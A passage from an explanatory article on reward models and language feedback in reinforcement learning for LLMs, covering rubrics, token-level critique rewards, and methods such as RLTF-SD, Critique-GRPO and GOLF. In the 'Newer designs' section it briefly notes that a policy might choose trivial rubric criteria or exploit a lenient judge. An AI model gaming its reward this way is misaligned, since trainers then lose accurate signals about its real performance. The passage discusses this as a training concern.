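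With the full method, the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 63.4%. The model also used words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

### The cost of a critique

The NVIDIA team estimates that a generative evaluation takes over 100 times the resources of a Bradley-Terry score, so 32 votes take over 3,200 times as much. It considers generative reward models much less practical for training policies, but still useful for small evaluations. NVIDIA's later training recipe, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), still used a scalar reward model with 72 billion parameters.

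Pairwise models require even more computation, because GRPO uses a reward for every answer in the group. Comparing each of eight answers with every other takes 28 evaluations, while a pointwise model needs only eight. In Song, Xie and colleagues' experiments, switching from a pairwise to a pointwise generative model cut the time spent on rewards from 560 to 210 seconds per training step, and the Bradley-Terry model was faster still.

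Pointwise scores can tie, which leaves no way to tell which answer is better. IRPM gave two answers the same score in 8.2% of benchmark comparisons. Averaging eight evaluations cut this to about 0.5% and raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 77.2% to 81.4%, but took eight times as much compute.

### Does higher accuracy train a better policy?

Benchmark accuracy is a good predictor of a reward model's performance when the model only has to choose among finished answers. Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt with a policy and used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring one, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. The quality of the selected answers correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports a similar relationship for maths and code.

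Accuracy was a much weaker predictor of how well training worked. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 scalar reward models, using PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. Accuracy helped identify the worst reward models, but those with accuracies between 49.8% and 68.5% produced similarly good policies. Some of the most accurate reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers doesn't show how well a reward model will judge the answers that a particular policy writes.

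NVIDIA's results even reverse the order. The team used three Bradley-Terry models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which began with a score of 62.4 on Arena Hard, a chat benchmark on which a language model judges the answers:

| Reward model | RM-Bench (%) | Policy's Arena Hard score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 82.4 | 69.8 |
| English | 79.9 | 87.0 |
| Older baseline | 70.7 | 80.7 |

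The reward model with the highest accuracy on RM-Bench produced the weakest policy. However, each policy was trained on the prompts from its reward model's training data, so differences in the prompts may explain part of the gap.

A reward model's robustness may matter as well as its accuracy. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much reward models lose confidence in the better answer after changes such as typos, new formatting or translation. They then used ten of the models to train policies on both clean and altered text. The altered text harmed policies more when their reward models were more fragile, with a rank correlation of −0.88. However, they chose five robust and five fragile models, which tends to make a correlation stronger than it would be in a typical sample.

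A generative model's advantage can also disappear when its verdicts are used as rewards. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a Bradley-Terry model and a generative model on the same NVIDIA data, with the same 3-billion-parameter base. The generative model was clearly better at ranking answers. They then used each model to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. For the generative model, the reward was the probability of its verdict, as in GenRM. The two policies won similar shares of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, another chat benchmark, at 30.5% and 31.4%.

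One reason is that a critique arguing for answer A makes the verdict "A" almost certain, so narrow and clear wins earn nearly the same reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues instead had the generative model compare the answers in each group with one another and rewarded each answer by its number of wins. This raised the policy's win rate to 36.4%, and to 37.8% with eight votes per comparison. The Bradley-Terry model kept its ordinary scores, so part of the gain may come from using ranks, which could also be computed from a scalar model's scores.

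In the Alibaba team's experiments, better critiques made a larger difference to policies than to accuracy. The team's 7-billion-parameter reward model was less than two points more accurate on average than the version trained on verdicts alone. The policy trained with it won 52% of comparisons on a newer version of Arena Hard and lost 39%, averaged over four judges, and wrote shorter answers. Critiques also helped in best-of-N sampling on programming problems, where the policy solved 77.1% without selection. When the verdict-only model chose among eight attempts, the success rate fell to 75.0%. When the model trained with human critiques chose, it rose to 86.0%.

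## How are written criteria and comments turned into rewards?

A generative reward model has no fixed criteria, so it can comment on the structure of one answer and the facts of the next. A rubric lists the criteria in advance, and the judge only decides whether the answer meets each one. Developers can also turn comments on particular phrases into separate rewards for different parts of an answer.

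### The rubric formula

Each prompt has its own list of criteria with weights. A positive weight marks something the answer should do, and a negative weight marks a fault. A judge reads the prompt, the answer and the criteria, and gives each criterion a mark g, which is 1 if the description fits the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the marks as follows:

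R = [sum of w × g over positive weights + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over negative weights] / sum of all |w|

Here is a small rubric for the faulty Python function, which should stop before n but includes it:

| Criterion | Weight | Does it fit? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns whole numbers starting at 1 | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Stops before n | 2 | No | 0 |
| Contains code that the task doesn't need | −1 | No | 1 |

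The reward is (3 + 0 + 1) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 4/6, or about 0.67.

Under GRPO, giving a point for avoiding a fault has the same effect as subtracting a point for committing it. Subtracting would lower every answer's reward by the same amount, including the 1/6 that an empty answer would earn, and GRPO cancels such a shift when it subtracts the group's average.

Partial credit matters more. Suppose the policy writes four functions, three with the stray `+ 1` and one that meets neither requirement but has no unneeded code. All four fail a strict unit test, so GRPO gets no learning signal. The rubric gives the first three functions 4/6 each and the last one 1/6, which GRPO converts to advantages of 0.58 and −1.73. The update moves the policy away from the worst function but also makes the `+ 1` more likely, at least until a correct function appears in a group.

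### From general principles to a rubric for each prompt

An early use of written criteria in training was Anthropic's method for making an assistant less harmful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 principles, one of which asks for the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. After a stage in which the assistant learned from its own revised answers, the AI-feedback stage worked like this:

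1. The assistant writes two answers to a prompt designed to provoke harmful behaviour.
2. A program picks one principle at random. A separate language model reads the principle and both answers, labelled A and B, and gives a probability to each label.
3. These probabilities become training targets for a scalar reward model. If A gets 0.8, the reward model learns to predict an 80% preference for A.
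4. The reward model scores the assistant's answers during reinforcement learning.

Anthropic used 182,831 of these comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. It also tried letting the language model reason before choosing, but this pushed the probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and the trained assistant's answers became more extreme. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% probability corresponds to a score difference of only about 0.4.

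Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. However, they were instructed to prefer answers that explained a refusal over evasive ones, whereas the older human labels had tended to reward evasiveness. Part of the gain may therefore come from a change in what counted as a good answer.

The same 16 principles applied to every prompt, so none could specify, for example, the right dose of a drug. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions its own rubric. OpenAI's GPT-4o or o3-mini generated the rubrics from each question and a reference answer, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. One rubric is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. It labels the correct formula and a recommendation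 of about 150 milliequivalents as essential, and it labels as important an explanation of why doctors correct the acidosis only partially.

A rubric can also repeat mistakes from its question. One chemistry question in the collection is about "immulcifiers", presumably meaning emulsifiers, and its rubric rewards an explanation of how immulcifiers affect solubility.

Gunjal and colleagues tested two ways to get from the criteria to a reward:

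- **Explicit aggregation:** The judge marks every criterion separately, and a program calculates the weighted average. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Faults have a weight of 0.9, but the criteria describe their absence ("avoids misinformation"), so no negative weights are necessary.
- **Implicit aggregation:** The judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10.

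With 16 answers per prompt, the explicit method needs about 120 marks and the implicit method only 16 ratings. The implicit method also gave the best results overall in *Rubrics as Rewards*. It doesn't use the weighted formula, and the rubric helps by showing the judge what to look for.

### How much do rubrics add to a judge's rating?

Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. One set of experiments compared several rewards on 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark that grades answers against rubrics written by physicians:

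| Basis of the judge's rating | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9 |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7 |
| A model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8 |
| A model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |

The best rubric raised the score by 12 percentage points over the plain rating. Showing the judge the reference answer without any rubric raised it by almost eight, so the rubric format itself added about four.

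Part of the gain may come from the rubric writer knowing more than the judge, but this doesn't seem to be the main reason, because rubrics that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote without reference answers still led to a score of 31.9%. In a separate test, removing the importance labels made little difference, giving 38.8% compared with 37.2% for the full rubric. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%.

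HealthBench favours this kind of training because it grades answers by rubric and, in the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, is a more independent check. The relative gain over plain ratings was up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

### Checklists and scalar reward models

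*Rubrics as Rewards* didn't include a trained scalar reward model in its comparisons, but *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested two. Its checklists consist of yes-or-no questions about everyday requests to chatbots. To write the checklists, the researchers first had small models answer each request, with varying success. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then listed the ways an answer could fail and rated each item's importance from 0 to 100.

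For each item, the large model scored an answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores. Language models are unreliable at tasks such as counting letters, so where possible the researchers also used a small program to check the item and averaged its result with the model's score. They treated the answer with the higher weighted total as the better of two. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these preferences with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one without calculating a reward during training.

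The other methods in the table used the same procedure with a different source of preferences. InFoBench and FollowBench test whether answers follow detailed instructions. The Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval scores are corrected for style or length.

| Source of preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Judge without a checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
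| ArmoRM (scalar) | 83.5 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Skywork (scalar) | 82.0 | 69.5 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

Checklists were the only source that improved the model on every benchmark, but the paper's title is too broad. Checklists clearly beat the scalar reward models on FollowBench, but only narrowly on InFoBench, and the Skywork reward model produced the better policy on both chat benchmarks. This is plausible, since a checklist covers what the user asked for, while a model trained on human preferences may also capture qualities that nobody thought to list.

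The same 72-billion-parameter model judged answers with and without a checklist, so the judge's size can't explain the advantage of checklists over plain ratings. When the large model wrote the checklist items from the request alone, without seeing any failed answers, the FollowBench score fell from 75.3 to 72.8. Scoring took about four days on eight H100 processors, though using five scores per item instead of 25 cut the time by more than half and preserved much of the benefit.

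### Newer designs

Developers have since adapted the marks and the formula. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, uses marks from 0 to 4. The weighted average makes up half of the reward, and the rest depends on format, citations and the use of search. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the judge writes a short rationale before it awards 0, 0.5 or 1 for a criterion. For some criteria, the judge only extracts the relevant result from the answer, and a program scores it.

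Rubrics can also supplement verifiable rewards. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes training that used verifiable rewards for problems with known answers and rubrics for open-ended questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. The survey also mentions rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

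The Chinese company Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, describes a "self-critique rubric reward" for tasks without a verifiable answer. The model compares pairs of its own answers against written criteria, and Moonshot uses tasks with verifiable answers to keep improving the model's judgement.

In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the policy writes a rubric before it answers. The reward depends partly on that rubric and partly on an independent one, because a policy graded only on its own criteria could choose trivial ones. A policy can also exploit a rubric it didn't write if the judge is lenient or the criteria are incomplete.

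### Rewards for parts of an answer

A rubric's total score doesn't identify the `+ 1` as the mistake, even when the rubric includes the criterion "stops before n". Identifying it requires separate rewards for separate parts of the answer.

Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, obtained such rewards from a critic. In one task, the policy had to continue a film review in a positive tone. The critic identified positive and negative phrases, and each token in them received +1 or −1. Training used a weighted sum of these rewards and the usual score for the whole text, which arrived at the last token:

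reward = 1 × score for the whole text + 0.2 × reward for the phrase

They also trained GPT-2 Large, an early language model, to avoid toxic text. When trained on only the overall score, it produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 4.4% of prompts. Adding rewards based on GPT-3.5's criticism reduced this to 0.7%. In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was both policy and critic, and this method did better than ordinary training even when both used the same total computation.

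When a task takes many steps, a critic can judge each step instead. In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 which steps helped carry out instructions such as putting a clean slice of lettuce in the fridge. Taking the lettuce to the sink helps, while cooking it doesn't. They trained a smaller model to give these yes-or-no verdicts, then trained the policy to imitate the approved steps. One round of this in unfamiliar environments raised the share of completed tasks by 3.5 to 12 percentage points.

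### How Text2Grad works

*Text2Grad*, presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026, starts from a full written critique. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, describe a process with five steps:

1. GPT-4o reasons about an answer and writes a critique. It then quotes the good and poor phrases that the critique supports, with at most two of each for a summary.
2. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model learns from these examples to write the critique and the list of phrases itself. It serves as the reward model.
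3. During training, the policy writes an answer and the reward model criticises it.
4. A program finds the quoted phrases in the answer. It gives each token in a good phrase +1, each token in a poor phrase −1, and all other tokens 0.
5. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, turns these rewards into an advantage for each token and updates the policy.

PPO's advantage for a token includes the rewards of later tokens, because earlier choices can lead to later mistakes. Leaving out the KL penalty and PPO's running prediction of future rewards, the advantage of token t is

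Aₜ = δₜ + 0.95 × δₜ₊₁ + 0.95² × δₜ₊₂ + …

where δ is the +1, −1 or 0 from step 4, and 0.95 is a typical discount. Suppose the reward model marks only `+` and `1` in the faulty function as poor, and each is one token. The `1` gets an advantage of −1 and the `+` gets −1.95. The correct `n` just before them gets −1.85, and even a token 20 places before the `+` gets about −0.70. Only the closing brackets after the mistake escape blame completely. PPO's prediction of future rewards can offset part of this, but the update is less precise than the marked phrases suggest.

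Wang and colleagues calculate that a reward 20 tokens before the end of an answer has about 2.8 times the influence it would have at the end, and conclude that their feedback is nearly three times as effective for early tokens. But that factor is 1/0.95²⁰, which comes entirely from the discount of 0.95 per token, so it is little evidence of how valuable language feedback is.

Their experiments are better evidence. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama models for three kinds of task and compared the results with those of PPO using one score per answer. They also tested a version in which GPT-4o marked phrases without first reasoning about the answer.

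| Test | PPO | Text2Grad without reasoning | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: ROUGE-L | 0.262 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| Code: average of four tests (%) | 62.5 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| Questions: AlpacaEval 2 | 32.4 | 28.6 | 34.7 |
| Questions: ARC-Challenge (%) | 82.7 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| Questions: MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.43 | 7.49 | 7.58 |

ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human-written summary, so it is only a rough guide to quality. For code, the success rate rose from 55.8% to 61.6% on the stricter version of the MBPP benchmark, but only from 61.0% to 61.6% on the stricter version of HumanEval.

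### What do more precise rewards gain?

More detailed rewards don't help if they are in the wrong places. Without the reasoning step, Text2Grad did worse than ordinary PPO on code and AlpacaEval. PPO with a process reward model, which scores individual steps, also did worse than ordinary PPO on summaries and code. In another test, labelling about 70% of the tokens in each summary instead of about 30% reduced ROUGE-L from 0.291 to 0.196, roughly its level before reinforcement learning. Many of the extra labels were on function words such as "the" and "of" and added noise. Cao and colleagues had earlier found that assigning rewards at random to the same proportion of tokens brought no improvement over the overall score.

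These results support the idea that a critique helps by locating the mistake. They also show how much depends on the reward model. On general questions, it found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as poor, and only 46% of the tokens it marked as poor matched GPT-4o's labels. On code, the figures rose to 71% and 84%, perhaps because GPT-4o's labels there drew on test results and error messages.

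With three possible rewards per token, the feedback on a 100-token answer could carry up to 158 bits, compared with one bit for a pass or fail. The actual amount is much smaller because the reward model marks only a few phrases. Song and colleagues object that such rewards turn text back into ordinary numerical signals, which is somewhat too strong given how much information the rewards can carry.

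The objection applies more strongly to meaning. A phrase gets the same −1 whether it is false, rude or repetitive. A penalty on `+ 1` makes those tokens less likely but doesn't convey the correction in "Don't include n", so the policy has to find the replacement by trial and error.

Omissions are even harder to handle, because there are no tokens to penalise. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection. The phrases marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", which GPT-4o may have rated as less important than the missing point. Training makes those phrases less likely, but nothing in the rewards indicates that the summary should mention the fear of rejection.

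## How does a model learn from answers revised after criticism?

Penalising the wrong words doesn't supply the missing ones, but a revised answer can contain them. If a critique points out that a summary leaves out the writer's fear of rejection, the model can add it on a second attempt, and the better summary can serve as a training example. Methods of this kind follow four steps:

1. The policy writes an answer y₀ to a prompt x₀.
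2. A person or a model writes a critique.
3. A model reads x₀, y₀ and the critique, which together form a longer prompt x₁, and writes a revised answer y₁.
4. Training makes y₁ more likely as an answer to x₀, the original prompt without the critique.

For the faulty Python function, the critique is "Don't include n" and the revised answer uses `range(1, n)`. Training then makes `range(1, n)` more likely when the prompt contains only the task. The critique isn't part of the loss, so it affects the weights only as far as the revised answer reflects it.

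### Imitating revised answers

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) called this approach *imitation learning from language feedback* and tested it on summaries of Reddit posts. For each of 5,000 posts, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters wrote a summary, and an annotator described its most important shortcoming. The model then wrote five revisions, and a language model estimated how likely each was to incorporate the feedback. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the top-rated revision from the post alone.

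They derived this procedure from a reward-based goal. The ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the answer's quality and β controls how strongly the policy favours the best answers. Nobody can sample from this policy directly, so they sampled revisions and weighted each by its probability under the ideal policy divided by its probability of being sampled. They then assumed that all revisions were equally likely to be sampled, and they let β grow without limit, so that only the best revision of each summary counted. These simplifications reduce the weighted objective to ordinary imitation.

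Choosing the best revision was hard. Human evaluators preferred the model's choice to a random revision 56% of the time, but they preferred the longest revision to a random one 65% of the time. The method also needed a model that could follow criticism. When told to remove up to three specific offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the 6.7-billion-parameter version.

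Training on revisions worked at least as well as training on human-written summaries. But the best results also relied on a scalar reward model, trained on human comparisons, to select from 64 summaries generated by the fine-tuned model. Evaluators preferred the selected summaries to human-written ones about 50.8% of the time.

For code, unit tests can select the good revisions. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) used a 6.1-billion-parameter code model and simple Python tasks that it had never solved. For each program, annotators explained what was wrong and wrote a minimal repair, which took 27 minutes and cost $23 on average. This produced 195 usable examples. One copy of the model learned from the human repairs how to apply feedback. A second copy then learned only from the first copy's repairs that passed the tests.

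The share of test tasks solved on the first attempt rose by 10 percentage points, a relative gain of 38%. This was better than training directly on the human repairs or on the benchmark's own solutions. Feedback from a language model was far less effective than human feedback, and the repair model did worse when a comment covered several bugs.

In 2022, Anthropic automated the criticism with Constitutional AI, a method described by Bai and colleagues. In the first stage, an assistant trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour, then criticises each answer according to a written principle and revises it. The principles replace human comments on individual answers. Supervised training on the revisions produces the assistant used in the next stage, which relies on AI feedback.

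### Why practising revision barely improves first answers

A model trained by imitation learns nothing from revisions that fail. Reinforcement learning can use them, most obviously by training on the whole exchange. In this *multi-turn* training, the model answers, reads a critique and answers again, and is then updated to raise the total reward for both answers.

Song and colleagues, who also derived the 1/ε estimate for rare successes, point out that users usually want a good answer on the first try. Their goal is therefore the *single-turn* objective:

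J(π) = average of R(x₀, y) over prompts x₀ and answers y sampled from π(· | x₀)

Multi-turn training serves this goal only indirectly. When the revised function earns a reward, the update makes `range(1, n)` more likely when the prompt contains the task, the faulty function and "Don't include n", but users send only the task. The first answer gets some credit for the success of the second, but this credit could also reward first answers that are easy to correct.

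Song and colleagues measured the difference on Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying. After multi-turn GRPO, the model solved 63.6% of the puzzles on its second attempt, with a critique, but only 35.2% on its first. Ordinary GRPO, which never used critiques, reached 37.3%. The one clear exception was Binary Matrix, which asks for the distance from each cell of a grid to the nearest zero. On that task, multi-turn GRPO solved 95.0% of problems on the first attempt and ordinary GRPO only 12.5%.

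### The importance ratio

Song and colleagues' solution, *RLTF-SD* (reinforcement learning from text feedback with self-distillation), uses the revised answers to update the policy's response to the original prompt. The difficulty is that the revised answers come from π(· | x₁), while the goal concerns π(· | x₀). The standard correction is to multiply each answer's contribution by an *importance ratio*:

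w(y₁) = π(y₁ | x₀) / π(y₁ | x₁)

The denominator cancels the probability with which the answer was sampled:

sum over y of π(y | x₁) × [π(y | x₀) / π(y | x₁)] × R(x₀, y) = sum over y of π(y | x₀) × R(x₀, y)

The right-hand side is the single-turn objective for one prompt. The equation holds if every answer possible without the critique is also possible with it.

Suppose the policy writes only two versions of the Python function, one correct and one faulty. It writes the correct one 1% of the time without the critique and 90% of the time with it. The correct version has a ratio of 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011, and the faulty one has a ratio of 0.99/0.1 = 9.9. The revised answers earn an average reward of 0.9, but weighting each reward by its ratio lowers the average to 0.9 × 0.011 ≈ 0.01, which is the success rate without the critique.

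For long answers, the ratio becomes unmanageable because it is the product of the ratios for every token. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under one prompt than under the other, the probabilities of the whole answer differ by a factor of about 17,000. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, Song and colleagues found that the logarithm of the ratio averaged 142 for whole answers, a factor of about 10⁶². With weights this extreme, a few unusual answers can dominate the update.

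Limiting the ratio to a narrow range didn't make training stable enough, so RLTF-SD omits it. The update follows the average of

A(y₁) × ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀)

where A is the advantage and ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀) is the change in the weights that makes the revised answer more likely without the critique. This introduces a bias, because the update no longer estimates the exact gradient of the single-turn objective. In the example, the correct function now counts in full instead of at about 1%, so the policy moves much faster towards what it would write after a critique. Song and colleagues found this bias less harmful than the noise.

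The revised answer also has to make sense on its own, so the model is prompted on its second attempt to write a fresh solution that doesn't mention the previous attempt or the critique.

### The first-turn baseline

Suppose four initial answers earn rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0, and all four revised answers earn 1. GRPO would normally compare the revised answers with their own average, which is 1. Every advantage would be 1 − 1 = 0, so the policy would learn nothing from the three successful corrections.

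RLTF-SD instead subtracts the average reward of the first answers. That average is 0.25, so each revised answer gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the third revised answer had failed, its advantage would be −0.25, and the other three would still have 0.75. The failure would still contribute to the update, unlike in imitation learning.

A little algebra shows what the change of baseline does:

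r₁ − mean(r₀) = [r₁ − mean(r₁)] + [mean(r₁) − mean(r₀)]

The left-hand bracket is GRPO's usual comparison among the revised answers. The right-hand bracket measures how much the critiques raised the group's average reward, and it strengthens imitation of every revised answer by the same amount. This second term shrinks as the model's first answers approach the revised ones in quality.

Song and colleagues prove that their baseline doesn't change the average update, but the proof requires the importance ratio, which RLTF-SD leaves out. Without the ratio, the extra imitation changes what the policy learns, and the evidence for including it is experimental. In tests on Knights and Knaves and maths, the first-turn baseline gave better results than the second-turn baseline.

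They also considered subtracting each answer's own first reward from the reward for its revision. The third answer in the example was right both before and after revision, so its advantage would be zero, even though the revised version may be a clear solution worth learning from. This would usually make the updates noisier too.

### Results of RLTF-SD

The policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, wrote critiques of up to 200 words. The critic received the problem and the policy's answer but no reference solution. RLTF-SD still needs a reward for both the original and the revised answer. The reward came from checking the result for puzzles and maths, and from a judge for stories. The full method adds the usual reinforcement learning updates for both answers, at a lower weight.

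The table shows the quality of first answers, written without a critique. Puzzle and maths results are percentages of correct answers, and writing scores are out of 10.

| Test | Original model | GRPO | Multi-turn GRPO | RLTF-SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 |
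| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| LitBench (stories) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 |

The gains over GRPO are very large on the puzzles but only 2.2 percentage points on MATH500, a set of competition maths problems. Training on a harder set of problems raised the MATH500 gain to 4.0 points. Song and colleagues attribute the difference between puzzles and maths to how closely each test resembles the training data. The puzzle tests use new examples of the puzzles used in training, while the maths tests come from different collections from the training problems.

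Much of the improvement on LitBench was possible without any training. Feedback Descent, which uses written feedback to improve the prompt rather than the model's weights, scored 8.25. But it hardly helped on the puzzles, and it scored 5.30 on WritingBench, below the original model.

### Critique-GRPO

RLTF-SD asks for revisions throughout training. *Critique-GRPO* asks for them only when every first answer in a group has failed, which is when ordinary GRPO learns nothing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, designed it after finding that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still failed all four attempts at 29% of its training questions after GRPO training. They gave this model three kinds of critique of its failed answers:

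- A statement that the answer was wrong helped it solve 7.1% of these questions.
- The same statement with the correct final answer helped it solve 6.9%.
- A step-by-step critique from a language model helped it solve 55.4%.

Knowing the final answer was apparently of little use to a model that couldn't find a way to reach it.

Critique-GRPO adds some of the revised answers to the group of failures, preferring correct ones. Each answer gets a reward of 1 or 0, based either on a comparison with the known answer or on the verdict at the end of the critique. If the group has eight failures and one correct revision, the average reward is 1/9. Without division by the standard deviation, the revision gets an advantage of 0.89 and each failure gets −0.11.

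A correct revision often contains tokens that the policy would rarely choose without the critique. Critique-GRPO gives these tokens extra weight through the function

p / (p + γ)

where p is the token's current probability without the critique and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. When p changes, the size of the update to log p is proportional to γp / (p + γ)². With γ = 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.083, and one with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.090. If the objective used p itself, the weights would be 0.01 and 0.9, so the familiar token would have 90 times as much influence.

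The table shows average accuracy on eight maths, science and general reasoning benchmarks. Dr.GRPO is a version of GRPO with fewer normalising terms.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Base (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.0 | 53.2 |
| Imitation of correct revisions | 35.2 | 59.5 |
| GRPO | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| Dr.GRPO | 42.7 | 64.5 |
| Critique-GRPO: "incorrect" | 44.6 | 66.0 |
| Critique-GRPO: "incorrect" and the right answer | 45.3 | 66.3 |
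| Critique-GRPO: step-by-step critique | 47.1 | 68.3 |

Training a model to imitate correct revisions, which is essentially the 2023 method, did worse than GRPO without language feedback. Critique-GRPO did better than both, and it doesn't depend on a stronger critic. Qwen3-8B averaged 68.1% when it criticised its own answers, almost the same as with GPT-4o's critiques.

The critiques explain only part of the gain. On the 7-billion-parameter model, adding one random revision to each failed group raised the average by 0.6 percentage points. Choosing better revisions added another 0.7 points, and giving extra weight to unlikely tokens added 3.1. The average is sensitive to small benchmarks. The AMC 2023 set used here has only 40 questions, and Critique-GRPO answered nine more of them correctly than Dr.GRPO. Those nine answers account for nearly two-thirds of its lead in the average.

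Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for critiques. Suppose a solution has five steps with ten options each. With only a pass-or-fail reward, a model may have to search through 10⁵ = 100,000 sequences. If a critique always identifies the first wrong step, the model needs at most about 5 × 10 = 50 attempts. If the critique also supplies the correct step, about five are enough. This argument assumes a perfect critic, but only 60% of the step-by-step critiques in their preliminary test were valid.

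### Learning from a group's failures together

Different failed answers may each get something right. Suppose a function should use `range(1, n)`. If one attempt uses `range(1, n + 1)` and another uses `range(0, n)`, the first has the correct start and the second has the correct end. A model given both can combine the correct parts.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces GOLF, a method based on this idea. GOLF combines all the failed answers to a prompt and their critiques into one longer prompt, then samples a group of revisions. If none of the original answers succeeded, a successful revision replaces one of the failures before the update. GOLF uses the same kind of function as Critique-GRPO to give unlikely tokens more weight. It also trains the policy to write better revisions, which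 then provide better examples.

GOLF needs more than critiques. For maths, it uses known answers in both the rewards and the critiques. For chat and writing, Qwen3-235B writes the critiques and also decides the reward by comparing each answer with one from GPT-4o. The results below are for Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning:

| Method | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | Chat and writing (average score) |
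|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.0 | 19.6 | 61.3 | 54.0 |
| GRPO | 55.1 | 38.0 | 78.6 | 67.0 |
| Critique-GRPO | 55.5 | 37.9 | 77.6 | 67.0 |
| GOLF | 58.5 | 41.7 | 80.7 | 69.3 |

GOLF improved on GRPO by two to four points in every column, but Critique-GRPO's advantage disappeared. One possible reason is that the maths critiques in these experiments gave only the correct answer, which was less effective than step-by-step criticism in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

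The paper reports a much larger gain for Llama-3.1-8B on chat and writing, where the average score rises from 40.9 with Critique-GRPO to 50.2 with GOLF. GOLF's average includes a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 69.7%, compared with 43.2% for GRPO, although the text gives the AlpacaEval gain as only 12.7%. Without AlpacaEval, GOLF's average lead over Critique-GRPO falls from 9.3 to 5.9 points.

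Huang and colleagues also tested what each kind of feedback contributed. Removing the critiques lowered performance by 18.9% on chat and writing and by 4.9% on maths. Refining one failed answer at a time, instead of the whole group together, lowered performance by 12.2% on chat and writing and by 6.6% on maths. In maths, seeing other failed attempts helped slightly more than the critiques did.

GOLF reached GRPO's final chat scores in less than half as many training steps, but each step takes more compute because the policy generates a second group of answers.

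### Revising an agent's actions

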